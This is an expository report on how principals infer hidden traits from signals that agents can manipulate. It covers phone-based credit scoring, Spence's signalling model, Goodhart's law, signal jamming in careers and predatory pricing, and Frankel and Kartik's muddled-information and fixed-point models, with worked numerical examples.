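# Agents That Manipulate the Signals Used to Infer Their Type

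## Principals, agents and signals that can be altered

Many decisions depend on a trait that nobody can observe directly. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, an employer whether a candidate is good, and an AI developer whether a model is honest. Each has to infer the answer from something visible, which the party being judged can change. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, and computer scientists took it up later, often using their own terms. Both groups want to know how much a decision-maker can still learn from the evidence when those who produce it have a reason to alter it.

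*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) studies a South American telecom company that was moving some prepaid customers onto monthly bills. A monthly bill is a loan, here of about $30, and the company had little information about who would repay it. Only 34% of adults in the country had a bank account, and many credit files were nearly empty, but 89% of households had a mobile phone. The study used the call and text records of 7,068 customers who made the switch to compute about 5,500 indicators, such as whether a customer's usage followed a regular rhythm, whether it was growing, and how many places the customer called from. Each indicator predicted little by itself, but when they were combined into a score, the fifth of customers with the worst scores defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth with the best.

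The company here is the *principal*, the party that must judge someone and act on the judgement. The customer is the *agent*. The agent's *type* is the hidden trait the principal wants to know, in this case how reliably the customer pays. The principal infers the type from a *signal*, the phone record. *Manipulation*, or *gaming*, means changing the signal without changing the type.

The customers in this study had no score to influence, because Björkegren and Grissen computed it afterwards from old records. Those records therefore show something close to each customer's *natural action*, the signal an agent sends when nothing depends on it. After the pilot, the company began scoring customers in much this way, which gave them *stakes*, meaning something to gain from a more favourable inference. Björkegren and Grissen called some of their indicators "gameable" and advised lenders to prefer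 those that cost something to fake, such as spending or travel. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) quotes a data scientist at a large Kenyan bank who said that account activity was "subject to manipulation" by customers who had worked out that busy accounts earned higher limits.

The *informativeness* of a signal is how well it predicts the trait of interest. The numerical examples below use R², the share of the variation in the trait that the signal accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where the signal doesn't help the principal predict the agent's type, to 1, where the principal can infer the type exactly.

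### Improvement, gaming and noise

Suppose a customer learns that steady phone spending helps her qualify for a loan. She might put her finances in order, which makes her spending steadier. She might buy the same amount of airtime every Friday regardless of her finances. Or she might spread her calls over several SIM cards, so that no single company's record shows very much. The first two cases may look much the same in the lender's data, but only the first makes her a better risk.

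*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally defines the difference between improvement and gaming. For example, an employer's software might screen programmers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants might respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people more skilled, the applicants have improved. If skilled people merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions change the software's prediction but not the applicants' skill. Distinguishing the two cases requires a counterfactual judgment about what a person's trait would have been had she changed her features in this way. Under the paper's definition, a decision rule encourages improvement if the average value of the trait is higher after everyone has responded than before, and encourages gaming otherwise.

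Miller and colleagues show that a principal can encourage real improvement even by scoring a feature that does not cause the trait. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises contributions, and an employer scores only contributions, which cause nothing. Agents can still practise more, provided that raising practice and contributions together takes less effort than raising contributions alone. Whether a rule induces improvement therefore depends on the effort each change takes as well as on the causal structure, and a principal usually knows neither very well. Miller and colleagues also prove that a general method for designing rules that induce improvement could be used to discover the causal structure among the variables, which is a very hard problem.

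Much of the theory leaves out improvement. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes the classical machine-learning models as assuming that every response changes an agent's features but not its true label, and then drops that assumption. The simplification is reasonable for studying inference, since improvement changes the signal and the trait together and doesn't harm the principal. But it makes some real responses look worse than they are, such as cramming for an exam, which teaches students something.

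An agent can also add noise, which makes the signal less precise but need not raise it. Under Miller and colleagues' definition this counts as gaming, because it doesn't improve the trait. Noise can help a below-average agent because a principal with a poor signal relies more on the average. Suppose reliability averages 50 among borrowers, and both reliability and noise are normally distributed. The gap between the lender's best estimate and 50 is then, on average, R² times the gap between the borrower's true reliability and 50. With an R² of 0.8, a borrower whose true reliability is 30 gets an average estimate of 34. If noise cuts R² to 0.4, that estimate rises to 42, while the estimate for a borrower at 70 drops from 66 to 58. Noise therefore helps bad risks and hurts good ones, at least until the lender notices that bad risks tend to have thin records and starts to treat a thin record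 as a bad sign.

Noise does less damage to a score if it was already in the data when the lender built the score. Björkegren and Grissen point out that many people split their calls across networks to save money. This makes any one company's data sparser but does not bias the score, as long as the habit is equally common when the lender builds the score and when it uses it. The habit becomes a problem when people take it up because of the score or to escape a bad history. Mwesigwa and colleagues report, for example, that some Kenyan borrowers change SIM cards to cope with their debts.

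### Spence's benchmark

Manipulation does not always reduce the principal's information, as the best-known model in the field shows. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. He assumed, for the sake of the example, that education adds nothing to productivity, so getting an education to impress the employer is pure gaming in the sense above.

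There are two types of job applicant. A low type is worth 1 to the employer, and each unit of education costs them 1. A high type is worth 2, and each unit costs them only 0.5 because they find studying easier. The employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is a high type, so it offers them a wage of 2 and everyone else a wage of 1. Nobody has a reason to acquire any amount of education other than 0 or 1.5 units, so each applicant compares the wage minus the cost of education at those two amounts.

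| | Net pay with no education | Net pay with 1.5 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | None |
| High type | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | 1.5 units |

The low type does not imitate the high type, because imitation would cost it more than the resulting wage increase. The employer's belief is correct for every applicant, so the employer has no reason to revise it. Economists call this a *separating equilibrium*, in which the types choose different signals and the principal learns every type exactly. Any threshold between 1 and 2 produces this result. At a threshold of 0.8, the low type would net 1.2 by imitating and would do so, and the employer would soon find that some of the people it hired at the higher wage were worth only 1.

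The arrangement depends on a higher signal costing the better type less. This condition is usually called *single crossing*, because if we plot wages against education and draw a curve for each type through the combinations that leave it equally well off, the two curves cross only once. If both types paid 1 per unit, a threshold high enough to deter the low type would also deter the high type.

Single crossing makes separation possible but does not guarantee it. Spence found other equilibria in the same model in which education does not distinguish the types. Suppose half the applicants are of each type and the employer pays 1.5, the average productivity, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone then gets the 0.4 units, and the requirement persists although the employer learns nothing from it. Signals can also be too expensive to manipulate. Spence suggested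 the example of house ownership in loan applications. People could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the cost so far exceeds the gain that nobody does, and the lender can treat ownership as if it were fixed.

The principal learns the agents' types at the agents' expense. In the example with equal numbers of each type, everyone would earn 1.5 if education did not exist. With signalling, the low types get 1 and the high types net 1.25, so both are worse off. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much agents lose to signalling when types vary continuously. In the textbook case, an agent of type θ gains sθ from being recognised as type θ, where s stands for the stakes, and bears a cost of a/θ to send a signal of size a. The separating signal is then a = sθ²/2, which costs the agent sθ/2, exactly half the gain.

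The formula also shows that, under single crossing, doubling the stakes s doubles every agent's signal. The share wasted stays at one half, and a principal who knows the stakes can still infer each agent's type from the signal without error. A principal who keeps using the old conversion will overestimate types, mistaking type 2 for about 2.8, but will still rank everyone correctly. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, note that in such a setting the principal could not do better even by committing to a different rule in advance. Their own model instead lets agents differ in how readily they game the signal.

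### Goodhart's law

Most people who have heard of the problem know it through a paper on British monetary policy, *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), which remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The British authorities had adopted a new approach to managing money in 1971, and the paper's reprint (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The widely circulated version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase and a stronger claim, because it drops Goodhart's "tend to". According to Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart has since described the sentence to its author as "a throwaway line in a speech".

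Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities Goodhart had in mind can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The phone score fits this description, since regular calling habits were associated with repayment among people whose habits brought them no reward.

Goodhart's observation is valuable and has held up in many places, but it is not a model. It includes no agents, costs or payoffs, so one cannot derive from it when a relation will weaken, how fast, or by how much. Goodhart also did not specify what collapse consists of. The relation between score and repayment can break because every score has risen by 20 points, which the lender can fix by estimating the relation again, or because the scores have become scattered, which the lender cannot fix. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,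 2018) distinguishes several failures that share the name. Pressure also does not always cause collapse. In Spence's separating equilibrium, the relation between education and productivity holds however much pressure the employer puts on education.

The relation between a signal and a person's type can also weaken when nobody is trying to alter the signal. When Björkegren and Grissen trained one of their models on earlier customers and tested it on later ones, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of that drop reflects the shorter phone histories they had to use for the test, but none of it can be a response to the score, because no customer had faced it yet. A lender who saw the same drop a year after launching a score might well have blamed customers for gaming it.

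### Inflated, less informative or more informative

Once agents start responding to a rule, the signal may become inflated but stay as informative as before, it may lose information, or it may gain some. A small calculation shows how easy these outcomes are to confuse. In it, a score equals the trait plus unrelated noise, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so R² starts at 0.50. Agents then raise their scores in three different ways.

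| What agents add to their scores | Rise in the average score | R² afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adds 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Additions average 2 and vary (variance 1) for reasons unrelated to the trait | 2 | 0.33 |
| Everyone adds 2 plus their own trait value, so better types add more | 2 | 0.80 |

The average rises by the same amount each time. Score inflation, the usual complaint about gaming, therefore doesn't show on its own whether the principal knows less than before.

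A gain like the one in the last row also occurs in Spence's example. Nobody there would acquire education if wages did not depend on it, so the natural action is the same for both types and carries no information. The employer learns about applicants' types only because they manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found a milder form of this in simulations, where manipulation sometimes improved prediction because the willingness or ability to manipulate was correlated with the trait of interest. They suggest that a principal may want to keep a feature that only the people it is looking for can manipulate.

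Telling these outcomes apart requires an independent measure of the trait, taken both before and after the agents respond. Such a measure is hard to get. A lender observes repayment only among the people it lends to, so once it uses the score to decide who gets a loan, it stops learning about the people it rejects. Björkegren and Grissen could test their score properly because the telecom, which was still working out its approach, had given credit to almost every sort of customer, including those with near-worst credit records and those with none.

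## Theory: manipulation that the principal foresees (signal jamming)

A principal without an independent measure of the trait can still correct for gaming. If it knows what agents gain from a better judgement and what manipulation costs them, it can work out how far they will shift the signal and subtract that amount. Economists call this *signal jamming*, in which agents take hidden actions to shift a signal and the principal anticipates those actions but doesn't observe them. In the basic models, the principal's estimates are correct on average, but agents still manipulate the signal.

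### Career concerns

The best-known model of this kind grew out of a claim about managers. Eugene Fama, a financial economist, argued in 1980 that managers need no bonuses to make them work, because good results bring them better-paid offers later. Bengt Holmström turned the idea into a model in 1982 and found that it holds only under narrow conditions. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out the model and survey the work that followed. A manager's output in it is

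output = ability + effort + noise.

At first, neither the manager nor the employers know her ability, and only she knows her effort. Ability and noise both follow normal distributions. The employers, who are the principal here, pay her in advance, so this year's output cannot affect this year's wage. They also compete for her, so next year's wage rises one for one with their estimate of her ability. Effort does not change her ability, so effort made to impress employers counts as manipulation even though it also raises output.

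Employers cannot see her effort, but they can form an expectation of it, a*. They subtract a* from output and treat the rest as ability plus noise. Their estimate of her ability is then

average ability + w × (output − a* − average ability),

where w is the variance of ability divided by the combined variance of ability and noise. This weight equals the R² of output as a signal of ability.

An extra unit of effort raises output by 1 and the estimate by w. The manager benefits a year later, so she discounts the benefit by a factor δ between 0 and 1 and adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals δw. Employers can do the same calculation, so they correctly predict her effort. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) show that the two-period version of the model has only this equilibrium. Rodina (2017), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, points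 out that the manager's incentive does not depend on what employers expect. Another unit of effort raises the estimate by w however much effort they expect.

Suppose ability and noise have equal variances, so that w is 0.5, and there is no discounting. Effort a has a cost of a²/2, so its marginal cost is a. The manager chooses an effort of 0.5, at a cost of 0.125. The table compares this choice with making no effort, counting only her reputation and the cost of her effort.

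| Effort employers expect | Effort she makes | Average change in her estimated ability | Cost of effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

In equilibrium, employers expect effort of 0.5. A manager who stops trying produces 0.5 less than they expect, so they rate her 0.25 lower, which outweighs the 0.125 she saves by not trying. If employers expected no effort, she would gain by making some, so that expectation could not last. Hermalin and Weisbach compare her to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

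Employers learn as much as they would if nobody made any effort. Suppose a manager's ability and luck together put her 1 above the average. Without effort, she produces 1 more than the average, and employers attribute half of that to her ability. With effort, she produces 1.5 more than the no-effort average. Employers subtract the 0.5 they expect from effort and again attribute half of the remaining 1 to her ability. They know how much to subtract because managers who do not know their own ability all make the same effort.

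Agents put more effort into jamming a more accurate measure because principals trust it more. If w were 0.8, effort would rise to 0.8 and its cost to 0.32; if w were 0.4, effort would be 0.4 and its cost 0.08. Employers still benefit from the greater accuracy, but it comes with more manipulation.

All of this assumes that effort simply adds to output. Rodina gives examples of tasks where it does not. On a very hard task, people who shirk always fail, so the result depends on ability only if people try. On a routine task, everyone who tries succeeds, and only the shirkers' results depend on ability. Employers who correctly foresee that everyone will try therefore learn nothing about ability from the routine task, even though they know how much effort went into each result.

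### Entrants and shareholders

The term "signal jamming" comes from a theory of predatory pricing. Economists had often explained an established firm's price cuts after a rival entered its market as a message about the established firm, such as that it was tough or had low costs. In *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) assumed instead that everyone already knows what the established firm is like. The entrant is unsure of its own prospects and uses its current profit to judge them and decide whether to stay. The established firm cuts prices to interfere with that inference. In this report's terms, the entrant is the principal and the established firm is the agent, but the hidden trait is the entrant's profitability rather than a trait of the agent.

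The reasoning is the same as for managers. Suppose the entrant expects a price cut to cost it 10 in profit. It earns 5, adds back the 10, and concludes that it would earn 15 in normal times. If the established firm had not cut prices, the entrant would have earned 15, still added 10, and concluded that it would earn 25 in normal times. The established firm therefore has to cut prices to avoid making the market look better than it is.

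*Predatory Pricing Strategic Theory and Legal Policy* applies the theory to a dispute over coffee. In 1971 Procter & Gamble began testing its Folger brand in a few cities in the eastern United States, where General Foods' Maxwell House held 43% of the market. General Foods responded by selling Maxwell House below average variable cost in those cities, sometimes for less than the cost of the raw beans. The low prices lasted a year or longer in some cities. In Syracuse, General Foods also launched a new brand with packaging that imitated Folger's. Procter & Gamble preferred to let its test markets settle before expanding, and it took eight years to complete its planned move into the East. The Federal Trade Commission dismissed the case in 1984 because it found that General Foods lacked market power.

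An entrant in this position can see the price cut and still be unable to correct for it, because it doesn't know how many customers would buy its coffee at normal prices. It ran the test to learn that number. The coffee case is suggestive at best, since Procter & Gamble might have delayed only because it expected a price war in every new city.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) uses signal jamming to explain why managers might sacrifice a company's future for this year's earnings. In the model, earnings have a lasting part, which investors want to know, and a temporary part. A manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's on bad terms, for example by neglecting clients or by charging high prices that lose customers later. Investors see the earnings but not the borrowing. In equilibrium, the manager borrows the same amount every year, and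 investors work out the amount and correct for it.

How much the manager borrows depends on how soon she will sell shares and how strongly the share price responds to current earnings. Suppose she owns the whole company and sells 5% of it each year, the discount rate is 10%, and each extra dollar of earnings leads investors to expect 50 cents more in every future year. That dollar adds $5 to the company's market value, and she collects 5% of that, or 25 cents, on top of the dollar itself. By Stein's formula, she borrows until the last dollar costs the company about $1.45 the following year, whereas a manager who never sold would stop at $1.10. In effect, the company turns down any hidden investment that returns less than 45%, even though investors value its shares correctly throughout.

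Some economists had argued that this could not happen in an efficient market, because a manager who cares about the share price gains nothing from a trick that investors see through. Stein called it a fallacy to think that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying". Investors subtract the same amount from earnings whatever a particular manager does, so they would also mark down the earnings of a manager who reported honestly, and her shares would sell for less than they were worth.

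There is good evidence on managers for part of this theory. Hermalin and Weisbach describe work by Edmans and colleagues, who found that growth in research and capital spending fell in quarters when large amounts of chief executives' shares vested, which left the executives free to sell them. Companies usually set vesting dates years ahead, so the dates are unlikely to reflect current investment opportunities. The finding shows fairly clearly that executives respond to short-term stakes. However, research and capital spending appear in company accounts, while the managers in Stein's model cut things that investors cannot see. Stein himself noted that such cuts would be hard to find in accounting data.

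### When jamming is waste

Whether jamming does harm depends on what the hidden action produces. The borrowing in Stein's model is pure waste, because each dollar borrowed costs the company more than a dollar of future earnings and investors learn nothing extra. He contrasts this with Spence-style signalling, which also uses up resources but gives the principal information.

The effort of Holmström's managers is productive. If each unit of effort adds one unit of output, the best level of effort in the worked example is 1, where the cost of the last unit equals its value. The actual level of 0.5 adds 0.5 to output at a cost of 0.125, and employers who foresee this effort include the added output in the wage they pay in advance. The concern for reputation is useful here and, if anything, too weak.

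The incentive to make an effort can also be too strong. Hermalin and Weisbach calculate the return to effort over a ten-year career, with a discount factor of 0.9 and ability and noise equally variable. In the first year, an extra unit of effort is worth about 1.35 to the manager because it raises her wage in every later year. With the costs used above, she would make an effort of 1.35, although effort beyond 1 costs more than it produces. By the ninth year, employers know her well and her effort can affect only one more wage, so the same formula gives an effort of 0.09. In the tenth year, it gives zero. Effort need not fade in this way if ability drifts over time, because employers then always have something new to learn.

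A principal who wants to reduce jamming should therefore first find out what the agents are doing to influence the measure. Making the measure noisier, or giving it less influence, would save Stein's company money but reduce the output Holmström's employers get in most years of a manager's career.

### Agents who choose the noise

Subtraction can't remove noise, even when the principal knows how much noise there is.

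Hermalin and Weisbach consider an executive who does not know his own ability, dislikes risk, and can choose between projects with more or less predictable results. If ability and noise each have a variance of 1, the market puts a weight of 0.5 on the result, and its estimate of his ability has a variance of 0.5. If the market sees him pick a project with a noise variance of 4, it reduces the weight to 0.2 because the result is less informative, and the variance of the estimate also falls to 0.2. But if the market can't see which project he chose and expects the safer one, it keeps the weight at 0.5, and the variance of the estimate rises to 1.25. Because he wants the estimate to vary less, he prefers risky projects when the market can judge their risk and safe ones when it cannot.

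Agents who know their own type behave differently. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) studies a principal deciding whether to keep an agent, such as a fund manager or a politician. The agent is either good or bad and knows which. The principal sees a score that on average equals the agent's type. The agent cannot change that average, but can secretly make the score more or less variable, down to some minimum.

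If the principal keeps everyone who scores above a cutoff between the two types' average scores, bad agents have a reason to add noise. A bad agent's average is below the cutoff, so he needs good luck to pass. A good agent's average is already above it, so only bad luck can hurt him and he keeps noise to the minimum. Very high scores then come mostly from bad agents, because good agents' scores stay close to their average. The principal therefore does better to reject very high scores along with low ones.

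In a numerical example, half the agents are good and average 60, and half are bad and average 40. Each agent chooses the standard deviation of its score, which must be at least 5. The principal keeps anyone who is more likely to be good than bad. If every agent chose the minimum, the principal would keep those who score above 50, which would include 98% of the good agents and 2% of the bad ones. In the model's equilibrium, bad agents raise their standard deviation to about 20, and the principal keeps only agents who score between about 51 and 71, which includes 95% of the good agents and 23% of the bad ones. The principal rejects higher scores because they are more likely to come from bad agents. A score of 60 is between six and seven times as likely to come from a good agent as from a bad one, but a score of 80 is about a hundred times as likely to come from a bad one.

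The principal in this example knows exactly how much noise each type adds, and still makes far more mistakes than it would without the manipulation. Espinosa and Ray show that the principal still distrusts both very high and very low scores under several changes to the model, including letting agents pay to raise their average score. The result holds only if some of the noise is hidden. If the principal could see all of it, bad agents would have to choose the same noise as good ones to avoid giving themselves away, and a single cutoff would work again. A single cutoff can also survive if the principal already thinks well of the agent and scores are inherently noisy. When the principal starts out 75% sure that an agent is good and needs to be only 50% sure to keep him, the single cutoff disappears when the minimum standard deviation falls below about two-thirds of the gap between the types.

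The model also assumes that agents cannot adjust a score once they have it. An agent who could turn an 80 into a 65 would easily defeat the rule. Espinosa and Ray argue that fund managers can't do this freely, because capping gains in advance lowers average returns and hiding them afterwards leaves traces. The assumption seems reasonable for investment returns but less so for a sales figure that an employee reports himself.

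Evidence from real principals is thin. Espinosa and Ray report that the head of a Swedish fund company said it gradually dropped outside managers whose returns were too far above or below an index. Ordinary investors, by contrast, seem to move money towards the funds with the highest recent returns. Espinosa and Ray reply that luck in mutual funds is large compared with differences in skill, and that their model allows an ordinary cutoff in such cases. If so, mutual funds are a poor place to test the theory. Espinosa and Ray know of no systematic study of whether investors eventually start to leave funds that do too well.

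### What the principal has to know

In the worked example of career concerns, employers subtract 0.5 because they know what effort costs. Suppose instead that effort costs every manager half as much as employers think. Managers then make an effort of 1, employers still subtract 0.5, and they overrate everybody by 0.25. This mistake is fairly harmless because it leaves the ranking of managers intact, and employers can discover it when average output is 0.5 higher than they forecast. A principal who judges many similar agents can therefore learn the right correction from the average, provided that average ability has not also changed. An entrant facing a single established firm cannot do this because it has only one firm to observe.

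If manipulation costs differ between agents and the principal cannot tell whose are low, subtracting the same amount from every signal is wrong for some agents, and the signal loses information. Hidden differences in the agents' stakes cause problems too. Hermalin and Weisbach analyze a version of Stein's model in which a company's owners decide whether to sell their shares early and the market can't observe their plans. If the market trusted the owners to hold their shares, it would expect no inflated earnings, and the owners could inflate earnings, sell, and profit at the buyers' expense. That trust therefore can't be an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the owners always sell and inflate earnings as much as they can. Buyers expect this and pay no more than the shares are worth, so the original owners bear the whole cost of the manipulation. Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that this is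 one reason for securities rules that make controlling shareholders commit to a pattern of trading in advance.

The models also assume that principals reason correctly, which there is some reason to doubt. Hermalin and Weisbach review psychological evidence that people give too much weight to new information and too little to what they already knew. In the example, if employers put a weight of 0.7 on output when 0.5 was correct, the manager would exert an effort of 0.7, so the bias would increase jamming. People may also overcorrect for jamming. In *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games*, a laboratory study of market entry, entrants mistakenly stayed out even when the established firm had not jammed the signal.

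Whether the agent knows what the observer is trying to infer matters at least as much as knowledge of costs. Holmström's managers do not know their own ability, and according to Rasmusen's *Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (1997), the established firm in the original theory of predation does not know the size of the market. In Rasmusen's model the established firm does know the size of the market, and a rival tries to infer from the firm's earnings whether the market is large enough for two.

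The following numbers satisfy his conditions. Each firm pays 10 a year to operate. Two firms sharing a market take in 12 each if it is large and 8 each if it is small, and a firm on its own takes in twice as much. If the established firm in a large market earns its full 24 this year, the rival enters, and the established firm makes a total profit of 16 over two years. If it holds its revenue down to 16, the amount a small market would yield, the rival stays out and it makes 20, so it imitates a firm in a small market. If 60% of markets are small, a rival that sees revenue of 16 expects to lose 0.4 by entering, so it stays out of every market, including the 40% where it would have made money.

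The rival fully understands the manipulation but still learns nothing, because the amount of manipulation depends on the hidden trait itself, which leaves no fixed amount to subtract. The firm manipulates just enough to make small and large markets look the same. If being alone in the market is valuable enough and small markets are less common, a firm in a small market may instead give up enough revenue to fall to a level that no large market would ever produce, which proves to the rival that the market is small.

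*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) models a principal, such as a venture capitalist, who watches a noisy measure of an agent's performance over time and decides when to end the relationship. The agent knows his own type and can secretly inflate the measure at a cost. Expected performance often spikes shortly before the principal ends the relationship, so a sudden improvement is less reassuring than it looks. More transparency can make it harder for the principal to learn, and as both sides become very patient, the principal gets no useful information from the measure.

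## Theory: why information is lost when agents differ in their ability to game

Agents usually shift a signal by different amounts, so a principal usually can't undo gaming by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's signal. A borrower can raise her credit score by spreading the same spending over several cards, because scoring formulas give higher scores to people who use a small share of the credit available on each card. This doesn't make her more likely to repay. Some borrowers use this trick and others have never heard of it, and a lender who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

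*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models agents who differ in two hidden traits. The first is the natural action, which is the signal an agent would send if nothing were at stake. The second is *gaming ability*, which is how strongly her signal responds to incentives. An agent's gaming ability may be high because she is good at manipulation, because it takes her little effort or money, because she has more to gain than others, or because she has fewer scruples. In the basic model, the principal wants to know only the natural action but sees a single number that mixes it with gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik call this mixture *muddled information*.

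### How far each agent moves the signal

The simplest version of the model is linear. An agent has a natural action η and a gaming ability γ, and she sends a signal x. The principal puts weight β on the signal, meaning that it raises its estimate of η by β for each extra point of x. The parameter m, which is the same for all agents, measures the stakes or how easy the signal is to manipulate.

An agent who wants a high estimate can push her signal above η, at a cost of (x − η)²/(2mγ). One more point of signal gains her β and costs her (x − η)/(mγ). She stops when the two are equal, which gives

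x = η + mβγ.

If the principal puts no weight β on the signal, each agent takes her natural action. Otherwise, each agent adds an amount that grows with the stakes, β, and her gaming ability.

Suppose there are three borrowers, natural credit scores average 5, and gaming ability averages 3. If m is 2 and β is 0.5, then mβ is 1, so each borrower adds her gaming ability to her score.

| Borrower | Natural score (η) | Gaming ability (γ) | Score the lender sees (x) | Lender's estimate of η |
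|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Beth | 5 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Clara | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Ann, Beth and Clara all have the average score of 8, so the lender gives each the average estimate of 5. It has corrected properly for average gaming and is right about Beth, but it underrates Ann, who games little, and overrates Clara, who games a lot.

If all borrowers instead had a gaming ability of 3, differences in score would reflect only differences in natural score, so the lender could give the score its full weight (β = 1). Each borrower would add 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 points. The lender would see scores of 12, 11 and 10, subtract 6 from each, and recover the natural scores exactly, even though borrowers would manipulate twice as much as before on average. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, proves that also for scores built from several features, the principal can undo the manipulation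 if and only if agents are equally able to manipulate.

### Why single crossing fails

Spence's employer could separate good applicants from bad ones because education always cost the good ones less. Between Ann and Clara, who has the lower cost depends on the score. At a score of x, one more point costs Ann (x − 6)/4 and Clara (x − 4)/8. At 7, that is 0.25 for Ann, the better borrower, and 0.375 for Clara. The costs are equal at 8, and at 10 the next point costs Ann 1 and Clara only 0.75.

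So whether Ann or Clara scores higher depends on how much a point is worth. If each point is worth 0.25, Ann raises her score to 7 and Clara raises hers to 6. If each point is worth 1, Ann reaches 10 and Clara reaches 12, so the lender ranks Clara first even though she is the worse borrower.

If the borrowers had differed only in their natural scores, the better borrower would have had the lower cost at every score, and single crossing would have held. It would also have held if they had differed only in gaming ability, but the score would then have sorted them by gaming ability. Because they differ in both, many combinations of the two traits lead to the same score, and the score alone cannot distinguish them.

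### Earlier versions of the idea

Frankel and Kartik trace the framework to Prendergast and Topel's (1996) *Favoritism in Organizations*, which starts from the fact that most firms have no objective measure of employee performance and rely on supervisors' opinions. Supervisors like some subordinates more than others, so a rating reflects both the worker's performance and the supervisor's feelings about him. Here the supervisor shifts the signal rather than the worker, but the firm has much the same problem as the lender. The more it rewards good ratings, the more a supervisor can help a favourite by inflating his rating, and the less the firm learns about who suits which job. An earlier version, Prendergast and Topel (1993), argued that firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance. They do so even when workers don't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on risk aversion, the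 usual explanation for weak incentives.

Two later papers put the idea into the linear form used above. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) applied it to company accounts. Investors read a manager's earnings report without knowing how much she stands to gain from inflating it, so they can't work out the inflation and subtract it, as Stein's investors could because they knew what his managers wanted. Bénabou and Tirole (2006) applied it to good deeds. People differ in generosity and in how much they care about money and reputation, so paying or praising donors makes a donation weaker evidence of generosity.

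### The fixed-point rule

The weight β has been taken as given so far, but the principal has to choose it. Suppose the principal gathers data on agents' signals and natural actions, and fits a straight line that predicts the natural action η from the signal x. The slope is the covariance of x and η divided by the variance of x. If η and γ each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the covariance is 1 and the variance of x is 1 + m²β², so the best weight is 1/(1 + m²β²).

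That expression contains β, because the data depend on the rule the agents were facing. A principal who adopts the new weight changes the agents' behaviour, which makes the weight wrong again. A *fixed-point rule* is a decision rule that is the best response to the data produced under that same rule. In this example it solves

β = 1/(1 + m²β²).

When m is 2, the solution is 0.5, the weight the lender used for Ann, Beth and Clara.

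The right-hand side is also the share of the signal's variance that comes from natural actions, which is the R² of the signal for η. At the fixed point, R² for η therefore equals β. The rest of the variance comes from gaming ability, so R² for γ is 1 − β.

| Stakes (m) | Fixed-point weight (β) | R² for natural action | R² for gaming ability | R² for natural action if β stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
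| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

With no stakes, the signal would reveal η exactly. As stakes rise, it comes to measure mostly how good agents are at gaming. Its informativeness falls more slowly than stakes rise because a principal who trusts the signal less gives agents less reason to manipulate it. In this example, m would have to reach almost 1,000 before R² at the fixed point fell to 0.01. Unlike Goodhart's remark, the model lets us calculate how far the relation between signal and trait weakens.

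The last column describes a principal who estimated the rule before anyone was gaming, found that the signal matched the trait one for one, and left the weight at 1. Even after the principal corrects for the average amount of gaming, its average squared error when m is 1 equals the variance of η, so it could do as well by ignoring the signal and treating everybody as average. When m is 2, the error is four times as large.

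Frankel and Kartik suggest, in their later paper on manipulable data, that a principal might reach the fixed point by repeatedly gathering new data and adjusting. This works at low stakes. If m is 1 and agents respond to each new rule, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and converges to 0.68. If m is 10, the weight never settles. The first weight of 1 causes so much gaming that the next estimate is 0.01, which stops almost all the gaming, so the estimate after that is 0.99. The cycle then continues, and each rule fails just after the principal adopts it. Moving only halfway to the new estimate each time solves the problem. Starting from zero, the weight then goes to 0.5, 0.27 and 0.20.

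The fixed point can also describe a competitive market. A bank that gave credit scores less weight than the current data justify would make worse lending decisions than its competitors, so no bank has a reason to depart from the fixed point on its own. A single principal that could commit to a rule in advance would do better with a smaller weight.

### When higher stakes reduce information

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik let the agent's benefit be a function of the principal's estimate and the stakes, and her cost a function of her signal and her two traits. Under fairly broad assumptions about both functions, which do not require linearity, raising the stakes or making the signal easier to manipulate leads to an equilibrium in which the signal reveals less about natural actions and more about gaming ability.

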